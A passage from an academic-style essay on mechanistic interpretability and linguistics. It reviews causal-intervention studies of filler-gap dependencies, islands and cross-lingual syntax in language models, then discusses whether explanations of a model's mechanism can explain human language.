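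Testing for generalization doesn't rule out every parasite feature, though, since those in Pythia and Llama also worked on examples outside the training set. A direction that separates "man" from "woman" will probably separate "king" from "queen" as well, whether or not the network uses it to choose verbs.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it makes explanation trivial. They point out that philosophers faced this problem before, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object runs any program if we can match the program's states to the object's physical states however we like. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The new theorem is stronger than the old arguments because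 it shows that a match exists even with this requirement.

They answer that a network can implement an algorithm without that algorithm explaining its behavior. They accept that a network may implement every algorithm the theorem covers, since the map gives someone real control over the network's outputs. This control seems to fully meet Woodward's standard, and it would be enough to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. But we almost always want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after more training, and most of these algorithms are useless for that.

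Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces and can judge whether both pairs match or both differ. One hypothesis is that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. This predicts that a child who can tell an upward arrow from a downward one will also succeed with arrows, whereas a lookup table of shapes and faces predicts nothing about arrows. Similarly, an algorithm explains a network's behavior if it still describes the network on new inputs without any change to the map between algorithm and network. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that this happens from Huang and colleagues, who found that variables identified with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency.

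This seems right as an account of why lookup tables don't explain anything. It helps less with parasite features, which do carry over to new inputs. To exclude them, we have to require that the network uses the variable when nobody intervenes, which raises again the question of mechanism that Geiger, Harding and Icard hoped to answer through prediction. Someone who only wants to control a model may not care whether it meets this requirement. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, several explanations can be acceptable if they all support prediction and control. But a how-actually explanation has to identify the variables the network uses.

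### Comparison with ordinary underdetermination

Scientists often have more than one theory that fits their evidence, a situation philosophers call underdetermination. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Infinitely many curves also pass through any finite set of measurements. So rival explanations don't disqualify interpretability as a science.

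With unrestricted maps, the problem is worse than in most sciences. Physicists usually have to work hard to find a second theory that fits the evidence, but by the theorem, any algorithm for the task can be made to fit the network. The fit holds even under interventions, which scientists normally use to separate causes from correlations.

If researchers allow only simple maps between a network and its explanation, use controls, and test the explanation on new inputs, the problem of incompatible explanations looks much more like the one other sciences face. Researchers can also experiment on a network more freely than most scientists can on their subjects. Such experiments let them distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, two algorithms that networks can learn for modular addition.

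The choice of map remains especially hard to justify. Interpretability researchers often choose linear maps because they believe that networks encode variables linearly, then take the success of those maps as support for that belief. To check the method independently, they need cases where they already know the answer, just as astronomers could check a telescope by pointing it at a distant ship and waiting for the ship to arrive. Korznikov and colleagues built such a case for sparse autoencoders by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%.

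## What interventions on language models have found about grammar

Distributed alignment search can find variables that a network doesn't use, so its results need careful controls. Some linguists use it anyway, because a grammar test can't show whether a model handles different kinds of sentences with the same internal parts. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) found that models rely on similar sets of neurons for subject-verb agreement in sentences with similar structure. The most developed work since is about questions and related constructions, and the researchers hope to learn about language as well as models.

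### Fillers, gaps and islands

In "I know that she smiled at it", the object of "at" comes right after "at". In "I know what she smiled at", the object is "what", which stands at the front of the clause and leaves nothing after "at". Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty place the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. Many English constructions contain one, including clefts ("It was the gazelle that the lion ate") and topicalization ("The bagel, I liked"). Many linguistic theories give all these constructions the same underlying structure, although each construction has its own quirks.

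Some phrases don't allow a gap. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, although we can work out what it means. Linguists call such phrases islands, a term from John Ross's 1967 work. Islands matter to the dispute over innate grammar because children hear acceptable sentences, and nobody tells them which gaps are impossible. Followers of Chomsky have argued that children therefore couldn't learn the restrictions without some inborn knowledge of language.

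### Seven English constructions

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether Pythia models process seven constructions in the same way. For each one they wrote minimal pairs with and without a filler:

| Construction | With a filler | Next word | Without a filler | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked | period | I know that the man liked | him |
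| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | period | I wonder if the man liked | him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | question mark | Did the man like | him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | The boy and the man liked | him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | period | It was clear that the man liked | the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | was | That the man liked | it |
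| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | period | Actually, the man liked | the boy |

The researchers used distributed alignment search to learn one direction in the activations at each layer and word position. Copying the value along this direction from "I know who the man liked" into "I know that the man liked" should make the model predict a period instead of "him". If a direction learned from six constructions also works on the seventh, the model probably represents fillers such as "who" similarly in all seven.

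Two controls guarded against false positives. One was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but depends on number. The other compared verbs that need no object, like "ran", with verbs that do, like "liked". The next word is again a period or "him", so a direction that only made periods more likely would also work on this control. In single-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on the constructions left out of training than on either control, at every position the team tested. The main results come from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and two larger models gave similar results.

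Animacy, the difference between "who" and "what", had a surprisingly large effect. At the verb, matching the animacy of the training and test sentences increased the shift in log odds by about 4.3. Including the tested construction in the training set increased it by only about 0.5, which was not statistically significant. Standard accounts of gaps don't mention animacy. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald compare the effect to the finding that people reuse a sentence structure more readily when some of the words are also the same. Another possible explanation is that changing "who" to "what" usually changed the word expected without a gap from "him" to "it", and a direction tuned to one of these words may have less effect on the other.

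The team also learned directions from one construction at a time, to see which ones transferred best. In 16,622 sentences of web text, they counted 504 relative clauses and 308 embedded questions, but only six pseudo-clefts and six topicalizations. Rare constructions tended to be what the team calls "sinks", meaning that directions from other constructions worked well on them. Common constructions showed a weak tendency to be "sources", whose directions worked well on other constructions. The team thinks the model learns robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuses them for rare ones. There were two exceptions. Topicalization is rare but received little transfer, and relative clauses are the most common but supplied little. The team attributes both exceptions to grammatical differences from the other constructions. This is plausible, but it leaves very few cases to support the frequency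 effect.

Longer sentences, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", were a harder test because the same kind of gap is two clauses away from its filler. Directions from single-clause sentences worked as far as "nurse", before anything indicates a second clause. They largely stopped working at "said" and recovered by "liked". If the mechanism treated every clause alike, the directions should have transferred better.

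These experiments show that the models partly share a representation of fillers across constructions. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald propose that linguists may need to give frequency and animacy a larger role in their theories. They say that imperfect transfer could mean either that the models capture human grammar noisily or that human grammar is itself fuzzy, and that they can't tell which from their findings.

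### The same constructions with activation patching

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) worried that the learned directions depended on the words in the training sentences. They rebuilt the seven constructions with a vocabulary of 4,275 words and held out some of the words for testing. In Pythia-1b, distributed alignment search failed to generalize to the held-out words. Activation patching, which involves no training, gave consistent results on both sets of words.

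Patching also identified three attention heads, two in the eighth layer and one in the tenth, that carried information about the filler to the verb in all the constructions. The same heads stood out in 20 naturally occurring sentences. This is independent evidence that the constructions share a mechanism, even though the directions that first suggested this may be less general than they seemed.

Kumon and Yanaka also tested "any" and "ever", which normally need a suitable context, such as a negation, a question or an "if" clause. They found that the important components varied across the eight contexts they tested. Linguists have tried to reduce these contexts to a single condition, and an earlier probing study had concluded that a small recurrent network uses one. Because Kumon and Yanaka's method doesn't find sharing everywhere, their positive result for gaps is more convincing.

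They then multiplied the outputs of the three heads by up to 1.5 and gave Pythia-1b the BLiMP grammar test. Its scores on sentences with gaps improved or stayed near the maximum, even for types of gap that the search hadn't included. Its scores also improved on islands, on "any" and "ever", and on agreement past a distracting noun, so the heads may track sentence structure in general, not just gaps. The better scores on islands don't show how a model comes to rule out a gap there.

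### When "and" blocks a question

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, investigated how models rule out a gap inside an island. They studied phrases joined by "and", which don't always behave like islands. Ross's rule forbids a gap in one half of such a phrase unless the other half has one too. The rule correctly excludes "what she hates art and loves", but it also excludes "I know what she looked down and saw", which is acceptable.

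The human data came from Fergus, Belluck and colleagues (2025), in *Islands Result from Clash of Functions*, who recruited 442 people to rate 46 questions such as "What did she bake cookies and win?" from 1 to 7. About 20 people rated each one. Boguraev and Mahowald turned 33 of these into sentences beginning "I know what she" and measured how strongly a model linked "what" to the gap. If $S$ is surprisal, the score is

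$$L = \big[S(\text{it} \mid \text{what}) - S(\text{it} \mid \text{that})\big] - \big[S(\text{period} \mid \text{what}) - S(\text{period} \mid \text{that})\big]$$

The score is high when changing "that" to "what" makes an object more surprising and a period less surprising. Four examples show the pattern:

| I know what she... | People | GPT-2 | Pythia-410m | Qwen2-0.5b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
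| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| ate candy and developed | 2.11 | −0.76 | 0.19 | 1.34 |

The correlation between this score and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The models therefore track differences of degree that Ross's rule leaves out.

To find out how, the researchers examined the three models in the table. They learned a direction from ordinary pairs such as "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got", then tested it on pairs containing sentences such as "I saw what she went back and got". The direction had a large effect where the model already predicted a gap and a small one where it didn't. They concluded that the ordinary filler-gap mechanism also handles the test sentences, but that something blocks it to varying degrees.

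The evidence for a common mechanism is good, because a direction learned from sentences without joined verb phrases also works on sentences that have them. The evidence for blocking is less independent than it looks, because some correlation between $L$ and the effect of a swap is guaranteed. Swapping everything that differs between the "what" and "that" sentences would, by definition, shift the log odds by $L$, so a swap has little to transfer when $L$ is near zero.

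The next experiment tested blocking more directly. Boguraev and Mahowald took eight verb phrases that allow a gap and eight that don't, and learned a direction that made the model predict a gap after phrases like "baked cookies and won". Across all 33 phrases, the position along this direction correlated with $L$, including for phrases of intermediate acceptability. The direction had a strong effect in GPT-2 even before the second verb, but its effect in the other two models was weak until the last word.

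To find out what the direction represents, they then ran GPT-2 on 100,000 snippets of books from Project Gutenberg and ranked the snippets by their position along the direction found at "and". One end had phrases such as "crept up and stolen", along with "to" in "sat down to make". The other had "meat and bread" and "books and papers", along with "or" and "nor". This led them to a new hypothesis that "and" has a relational use, which links the steps of an event, and a purely conjunctive use, which just adds another item. On this hypothesis, the model represents the two uses differently, perhaps people do too, and a gap is acceptable to the extent that "and" is relational.

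Boguraev and Mahowald call this analysis "qualitative and noisy" and say that they can't rule out simpler cues such as transitivity. In their examples, the first verb has no object in all eight phrases that allow a gap and has one in all eight that don't. Many of the acceptable phrases also have a word like "down", "up" or "back" just before "and". The Gutenberg snippets at that end of the ranking include "walking back and forth" and "went in and out", in which "and" joins two directions of movement. The model could be responding to such words. The phrase "ate candy and developed" is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. It presumably continues with something like "a toothache", so "and" should count as relational because it links a cause to its effect, yet people rated the question only 2.11.

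### Other languages

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) learned directions in one language and tested them in others. For example, a direction learned from the English "I know that/what she saw" might also work on the Italian "So che/cosa lei vide". They used fifteen languages and four models, two of them built to be multilingual. Besides gaps, they tested subject-verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she" after a name. Not every test suits every language, since some, such as Chinese, have no grammatical number. The results on gaps come from seven languages, all European.

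Directions transferred significantly better between languages than to two controls. One control used a different grammatical phenomenon, and the other replaced the expected next words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" and "give" instead of "is" and "are". The evidence is weaker for gaps than for agreement. When the researchers changed the expected words to other grammatical ones, such as a comma instead of a period, the gap directions still worked better across languages than on other phenomena. But at most positions they did not work significantly better than on the control with arbitrary words.

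Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammatical features, for all three phenomena and at every position analyzed. Language family predicted transfer less reliably. In mGPT, the one model studied whose training data are public, the languages with the most transfer to and from other languages tended to be those most similar to the rest of the sample. The amount of training data mattered little for gaps and number agreement, but the correlation was 0.72 for gender. These comparisons involve only 7 to 13 languages.

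The models reuse something across languages, but it may not be grammar alone. Languages with similar grammar also tend to share related words and tokens, and the team had too few languages to separate these influences. Shared tokens can't explain all of the reuse, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

The proposal about people is that bilingual speakers may share more grammatical machinery when their languages are more alike. Researchers could test this with priming, in which hearing a structure in one language makes a speaker more likely to use it in the other. Psychologists were already doing such experiments with Spanish-English bilinguals in 2004. Researchers could now use the models to predict which pairs of languages should show the most priming. But a table of grammatical similarities would give nearly the same predictions, so the informative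 cases would be the pairs where the model and the table disagree.

### A child-sized supply of words

Pythia was trained on far more words than a child hears. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, therefore studied a model with the GPT-2 small architecture trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as an English-speaking child hears by age 12. The text comes from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on realistic amounts of data, and includes conversations with children, television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles.

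They compared direct questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalization, which is almost absent from it. After 100 million words, the largest effects of swapping along a learned direction were:

| Direction learned from | Tested on | Shift in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 |
| Topicalization | Topicalization | 9.79 |
| Topicalization | Questions | 7.82 |
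| Questions | Topicalization | 6.21 |

So a small model trained on limited data can also develop a partly shared representation. As in Pythia, directions worked better when animacy matched. Desai and Nair expected more transfer from the common construction to the rare one, but found the opposite. They suggest that the model may have developed a more specialized representation for questions. In Pythia, by contrast, topicalization was not a good source of transfer. The idea that models develop a mechanism for common constructions and reuse it for rare ones therefore needs more support.

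Desai and Nair were more interested in the timing. After 10 million words of training, the equivalent of the input of a child between two and five, the shift was only about 3, yet children show some sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at 18 months. They conclude that predicting the next word is not enough, and that models of how children learn need language-specific biases.

Their experiment shows that this network needs more text than a child does, but not that what it lacks is specific to language, because children also see what people are talking about and interact with them. The measure is also hard to compare with children's behavior, because nobody knows what shift would correspond to the sensitivity of an 18-month-old. The researchers treat a shift above 8 as strong, based on earlier results from Pythia models, but a shift of 3 already multiplies the odds by about 20.

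### Could the hypotheses have come from elsewhere?

None of these papers reports using human subjects to test a hypothesis that came from inside a model. Boguraev and Mahowald suggest a priming experiment and an eye-tracking experiment but leave both to others.

Most of the hypotheses could have come from behavior or from collections of text, and some already had. Linguists proposed a common structure for gaps decades ago, based on their own judgments of sentences. *Subject islands do not reduce to construction-specific discourse function* (2025) supports a version of this proposal with three experiments in which people showed the same kind of island effect in questions, relative clauses and topicalization. Word counts are enough to suggest that frequency matters.

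The study that supplied the human ratings is an even closer precedent for the hypothesis about "and". Fergus and colleagues proposed that "and" ranges from a logical use, which joins two separate events, to one that describes a single complex event. They asked people whether sentences like "She woke up and thought of a great solution" described one event or two. The more often people answered "one" for a sentence, the more natural others found the corresponding question, but ratings of the original sentences didn't change with those answers.

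A less direct measure gave the same result. We normally say "She doesn't like to drink gin or eat steak", because "and" sounds odd after the negation. But "She didn't wake up and think of a great solution" sounds fine, which suggests a single event. The two measures correlated at 0.77. In another experiment, people rated questions higher if they had first read a negated sentence with "and", which encouraged them to think of one event. This experiment, which didn't require a language model, is evidence of a causal effect in people.

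Goldberg's *When the functions of constructions clash* extends this explanation to many kinds of island and reports that changing a sentence's prosody alters the judgments of both people and a language model as predicted. GPT-2 groups some uses of "and" with "to", which resembles Ross's 1967 suggestion that "went to the store and bought" comes from "went to the store to buy". Other linguists have since argued convincingly against Ross's suggestion.

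Interventions added information about the models by finding parts that transformers share across constructions. In an earlier behavioral study, researchers added clefts or topicalization to the training text of recurrent networks and found no improvement on other constructions, which might suggest that those networks learn each construction separately. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* warns that finding a circuit doesn't establish that it implements a general linguistic rule.

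The most distinctive suggestion for research on people is to test how early they settle on one kind of "and". In GPT-2, information about whether a gap will be acceptable is already present at "and", before the second verb. If people settle that early too, eye-tracking might detect it as they read the first verb phrase. The ratings that Fergus and colleagues collected can't show this, because people gave them after reading the whole question.

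## Whether an explanation of a model explains human language

In Pythia-1b, the same few attention heads carry information about a filler to the verb in questions, clefts and relative clauses. A linguist might infer that people also handle all these constructions with one mechanism. The inference needs three premises:

1. The model performs the task by mechanism $M$.
2. People and the model behave alike on the task.
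3. Systems that behave alike on a task this hard probably use the same mechanism.

If all three premises are true, people probably use $M$ too. Interventions on a network can support only premise 1, and the other two need evidence about people.

Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argue that a model can be informative without sharing our mechanism. They point out that thermometers gave precise readings decades before anyone had a successful theory of temperature. In their view, language models are good models of the text they learn from and decent models of language learning under idealized conditions. The models may also capture which sentences are possible or likely in a language without capturing how speakers produce them. Linguists could use such a model, but explaining its mechanism would not explain how people produce sentences.

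### Two conditions from neuroscience

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) argues that language models can already give how-possibly explanations of human language but not how-actually ones. For the stricter how-actually explanations, it uses two conditions that *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) developed from the requirement that a model's variables correspond to parts of the mechanism.

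One condition is that we can run the model on the task. It must take the same kind of input as people and predict how they behave, including their mistakes. The other condition concerns the model's internal activity. No neuron in one monkey has an exact counterpart in another, so researchers compare two monkeys by fitting a function that predicts one animal's recordings from the other's. Cao and Yamins require the same kind of function between model and brain. If a linear map is enough to predict one monkey's recordings from another's, researchers may use only a linear map to predict a monkey's recordings from the model. This comparison between animals gives researchers an independent reason to restrict the map, which they don't have when they map a network onto an algorithm.

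Suzuki and Sugawara say that some models of vision meet both conditions. Networks trained to name the objects in photographs make errors like those of people and monkeys. Their lower layers best predict activity in the early visual area V1, their middle layers correspond to the later area V4, and their highest layers best predict activity in the inferotemporal cortex, which comes later still.

### Marr's levels

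The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what function the system computes and why that function suits its purpose. The algorithmic level covers the representations the system uses and the steps it takes. The implementation level covers how neurons or transistors carry out those steps.

The Fibonacci numbers show how the levels come apart. They start with $F_0 = 0$ and $F_1 = 1$, and after that

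$$F_n = F_{n-1} + F_{n-2}$$

One program finds the Fibonacci number $F_{20}$ by working up the sequence, adding the last two numbers each time, which takes 19 additions. Another finds it by adding $F_{19}$ and $F_{18}$, and works out each of those from scratch by splitting it into the two numbers before it in the same way, which takes 10,945 additions. Both print 6,765, so the programs can be told apart by how long they take but not by their answers.

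A grammar test compares a model's answers with people's, so a model that passes it matches people at the computational level at most. Reading times and characteristic errors are better evidence about the algorithm because they reflect more of how people process sentences.

### Better predictors, worse readers

In garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", readers usually take "man" as a noun, get stuck at the second "the", and have to start again with "man" as the verb. If surprisal fully explained reading difficulty, a model's surprisal should be high enough where readers get stuck to account for the delay. But a large 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, cited by Suzuki and Sugawara, found that surprisal consistently predicted too little difficulty. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* argues that some networks can do better.

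The problem also arises with ordinary text. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, review studies that time people reading ordinary stories and newspaper editorials, then measure how much a model's surprisal helps predict the time spent on each word. In the older studies, models that were better at predicting the next word also fitted the reading times better. From about 2022 this reversed, and more accurate models fitted worse. One of the studies they cite found the best fit at about two billion tokens of training text, whereas Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion.

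Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to memory. A large model is trained on so much text, and retains so much of it, that it gives "Tupelo" a high probability after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers don't know where Elvis was born. In a regression analysis, proper names were much more predictable for models than for people, and the gap was larger for larger models. Models also have nearly perfect access to earlier words in the text. When a passage occurs twice, they give its words probabilities near 1 the second time, but people predict them much less well.

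With this second kind of memory, an attention head that carries "plural" from "keys" to the verb can read the earlier position directly, however many words lie between. People struggle to find the subject of "ate" in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and they make more agreement errors after a distracting noun than transformers do. So the component that explains the model's success at agreement may also explain why it behaves less like a person.

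The training data differ as well. Llama 3's training text was about 150,000 times as long as the 100 million words a child hears. The BabyLM challenge removes most of this gap by limiting models to 100 million words. Suzuki and Sugawara report that such models have scored about as well on grammar and comprehension as Llama 2, which was trained on trillions. But many of the best models went through the text hundreds or thousands of times. Children don't hear the same text repeated this way, and after 500 passes a model has processed 50 billion words.

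### What a good fit can't show

Even a model that predicted reading times perfectly might arrive at its predictions differently than people do. To further examine how GPT-2 and Pythia differ, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues looked at what each layer would predict if it were the last. They gave 2,398 unfinished passages to both models and to RoBERTa, which learned to fill in hidden words, and counted how many of each layer's ten most likely tokens were English words. The share of English words rose steeply with depth in Pythia, dipped in RoBERTa's middle layers and stayed fairly high through most of GPT-2.

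Some of that contrast may come from the method. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix to turn tokens into activations and activations back into tokens, but Pythia uses two separate ones. Its early layers could therefore contain plenty of information about words even if turning their activations into tokens produces gibberish. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think the separate matrices caused Pythia's low starting point.

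The Natural Stories Corpus, a set of reading times cited by over 120 papers, is a more awkward example. In May 2025 its maintainers disclosed that the original release had misaligned the times by one word. Researchers who thought they were explaining the reading time of one word had been fitting that of its neighbor, yet surprisal had still seemed to predict reading times well. This may be partly because readers often slow down a word late. Oh and Linzen also found the trend they describe in eye-tracking data from the Dundee Corpus, so it doesn't depend on Natural Stories alone.

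Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that surprisal taken from an opaque network isn't a theory even at Marr's computational level, because nobody can state which properties of the function matter. That seems too harsh on surprisal theory itself, which makes a definite claim about reading effort. But it's a fair criticism of researchers who try dozens of networks and adopt whichever fits best, since they learn which network to use for prediction but not why it fits.

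### Aliens, sharks and dolphins

Premise 3 could still be true if hard problems have few solutions. Cao and Yamins defend a version of this idea called the contravariance principle, which says that the harder a task is, the more similar we should expect its solvers to be. Two small networks learned different algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza, for the same sums, but a defender of the principle can reply that adding modulo 59 is much easier than using a whole language.

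The computational linguist Philip Resnik rejects the principle for language in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald. He imagines two aliens, Abbot and Costello, with billions of years of separate evolution behind them. Within a year of landing, they absorb nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists, and they let scientists probe their "brain-boxes" freely. Resnik sees no reason to expect the mechanisms of the human mind inside. He also points out that sharks and dolphins both have to catch prey in the sea, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes.

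Medical researchers who study other species to learn about people start with evidence that the relevant mechanism is the same. They study tumors in mice because mice share cancer pathways with us, and influenza in ferrets because ferret lungs resemble ours. Resnik says there is no such evidence for language models, though he is happy to use them as tools, for example to estimate how predictable a word is.

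Futrell and Mahowald reply that they would study the aliens at once. They argue that scientists who study dolphins would learn a lot if they were given a group of easily probed sharks. The scientists would have to ask what catching prey requires, whether some more abstract description covers both animals, and whether the animals' different mechanisms lead them to hunt differently. Futrell and Mahowald also expect more convergence than Resnik does. He thinks language divides into very distinct subproblems, while they cite evidence that people process sounds, grammar and meaning together. They concede that convergence in theory may not happen in practice.

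The reply is a good reason to study the sharks. It doesn't justify premise 3, because the dolphin scientists would have to study dolphins to find out that they use echoes.

### Comparing activations with brains

Researchers can use brain recordings to test the conclusion without assuming convergence. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared many language models with recordings of people processing sentences. Transformer activations predicted a substantial proportion of the brain activity that any model could possibly predict. Untrained transformers also predicted some of it, and Suzuki and Sugawara mention the possibility that the architecture alone resembles something in the brain.

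In 2024, Feghhi and colleagues reanalyzed the same fMRI data and found that simple variables, such as sentence length and word position, accounted for much of the models' success. Grammatical information from context added little. Activations differ from one position to the next, and if brain responses do too, a linear map can connect them through position alone. An untrained network's activations also vary with word position, so position could explain its success too, and simple variables can mislead researchers who use probes in the same way.

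Another obstacle, according to Suzuki and Sugawara, is that language has no agreed sequence of processing stages to compare with a network's layers. In vision, anatomists already knew the order of the brain areas, so researchers could check whether the layers lined up with them. When Tremblay and Dick surveyed language neuroscientists in 2016, they found no consistent definition even of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two most famous language regions. Until researchers know more about the brain, a high score could reflect a shared mechanism or a superficial correlation.

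### Claims about what is necessary

A model that fails both conditions can still refute a claim that something is impossible. Biologists once debated whether animals could evolve restraint in fights without selection for the good of the group. The Hawk-Dove game, a mathematical model from 1973, doesn't describe any real species, since its animals are all equally strong and remember nothing. But biologists can use it to show that selection acting on individuals can be enough to produce restraint. Suzuki and Sugawara think language models can be used this way in linguistics, as Schelling's checkerboard model was in the study of segregation.

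Their main target is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children hear too little language, and too much of it flawed, to learn its grammar without strong innate constraints. Any learner that acquired the grammar from similar evidence without those constraints would be a counterexample, even if it worked nothing like a child. Llama 3 isn't one, because it was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the argument is about learners with far less data, but BabyLM models come much closer.

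Researchers have not yet shown that language models learn the right things. Ziv and colleagues (2025) tested models on several constructions that linguists use in this argument. One is the English rule that allows "Who do you think saw her?" but not "Who do you think that saw her?". Another is a phrase that fills two gaps, as in "Which paper did she file without reading?". Many models did poorly, but Johnsen (2025) tested models that had been further trained to follow instructions, partly on two-gap sentences, and found that they generally made the right judgments.

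A single clear success would show that the innate constraint isn't necessary, whereas any number of failures might only mean that nobody has yet built the right network. But the success has to be believable as a way of learning language, which Suzuki and Sugawara say depends on background knowledge. It is more believable if models with different architectures and training data all behave the same way.

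If the counterexample holds up, we could give up the claim that children *must* have innate grammar, but they might still have it. Suzuki and Sugawara accuse Piantadosi of overlooking this possibility when he treats the success of language models as a refutation of Chomsky's approach. They accuse Kodner and colleagues of the opposite mistake, dismissing the models entirely because they don't show how people actually acquire language.

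### Impossible languages

Chomsky's followers have a separate reason to doubt that models could explain human language. Linguists call a language impossible if it has rules of a kind found in no human language, such as agreement with the third noun. Moro and colleagues argued in 2023 that the difference between possible and impossible languages is essential to the human capacity for language, and that language models don't capture it because they learn both kinds equally well. If so, explaining how a model learns English couldn't explain why human languages have the structure they do.

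In 2024, Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on English and on a range of altered versions of it. Every altered version was harder to learn than English. However, Ziv and colleagues reported that models often learned patterns found in no known language more easily than natural ones.

Both findings can be right, because languages can be impossible in many ways. Futrell and Mahowald think that neural networks favor languages in which words that help to predict each other stand close together. A network with this preference would have trouble with a change that separated such words, but might have no trouble with an unnatural rule that kept them close. Its preference would suit human language without being a bias toward grammatical structure. In a 2024 response, Hunter objects that Kallini and colleagues did not compare their impossible languages with ones based on phrases, as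 Chomsky's argument requires.

People may not clearly pass the test either. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language. They would rather ask which unnatural patterns are hard for a model, and why, than whether it can learn any of them. Interpretability could help explain why those patterns are hard.

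### The case against inferring anything about people

Critics can grant nearly everything so far and still object to the inference. Let $M$ now be the claim that people use the model's mechanism, and let $B$ be the fact that the model uses language much as people do. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(M \mid B)}{P(\text{not } M \mid B)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(B \mid M)}{P(B \mid \text{not } M)}$$

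Training adjusts the parameters until the model's output resembles human text, so $B$ was likely regardless of what goes on in our heads. Suppose the probability of $B$ is 0.99 if people share the mechanism and 0.9 if they don't. The last fraction is then 1.1, so odds of 1 to 10 that people share the mechanism rise only to 1.1 to 10. Resnik's example of the aliens illustrates the same point.

Similarities between models and people would be much stronger evidence if training didn't force them. For example, a shared mechanism would be a natural explanation if models slowed down where readers do or made errors where speakers do. But current models tend to differ from people in these cases.

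Katzir argues that language models differ fundamentally from human speakers. English grammar allows "The mouse the cat the dog the bee stung bit chased ran", but people can't follow it. Linguists explain this by separating competence, the grammar a speaker knows, from performance, which also depends on memory and attention. Katzir sees no sign of such difficulty in language models, and thinks the errors they do make are errors of competence. He compares treating a model as a theory of language to a "biplane theory" of flight.

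According to Ladyman and Nefdt, the philosopher Gabe Dupre goes further, arguing that a speaker's memory, goals and habits add their own patterns to text, not just random noise. So a model could capture every pattern in the text, and we still couldn't tell which ones come from the grammar. Ladyman and Nefdt reply that many linguists reject such a sharp distinction between knowing a language (competence) and using it (performance). Dupre's argument is therefore strongest against people who want models to reveal the kind of grammar Chomsky describes.

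Futrell and Mahowald's reply is mainly about what researchers could learn by comparing the two systems, and I find no good answer in it to the Bayesian version of the objection.

### When the mechanism is known

Most how-possibly results in this debate concern behavior. A model learned from certain data and passed certain tests, so learning of that kind is possible. Interpretability adds an account of how the model passed, which can strengthen or weaken the result.

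A network's success on a grammatical task is weaker evidence about human language if the network relies on a shortcut. A network that just matches the verb to the first noun hasn't learned the grammar in question, so it is no counterexample to the claim that children need innate grammar. A mechanism can also be genuine but unavailable to people. If a network finds the filler only because it can look up any earlier word exactly, its success is weak evidence about a child whose memory fades within a sentence.

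If the mechanism passes these checks, it gives linguists a specific hypothesis that competes with their own theories. The hypothesis is that one mechanism handles both questions and clefts, and works better when both involve "who" or both involve "what". Unlike the claim that some network can learn these constructions, it predicts which sentences should prime each other in people.

Suzuki and Sugawara place how-possibly and how-actually explanations at two ends of a continuum and think that more realistic training, as in BabyLM, moves models toward the how-actually end. Such training does make a possible explanation more credible, just as adding mortgage lenders to Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation would make it more like Chicago. But it can't show that people work the way the model does, which requires evidence from people.

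Researchers can get some of that evidence by changing the mechanism and checking whether the model becomes more like us. Oh and Linzen describe several studies in which limiting a transformer's access to earlier words improved its fit to human reading times. This supports the idea that the difference between transformers and people lies in memory. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object that researchers should start from a theory of the mind instead of altering a model until it fits. The objection is much weaker if the limit comes from independent experiments on human memory. The evidence is mixed, however. In 2025 Thamma and Heilbron gave transformers a humanlike fading memory and found that the models learned language better but predicted reading times worse.

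## Whether a predictive model contains laws that can be read out of it

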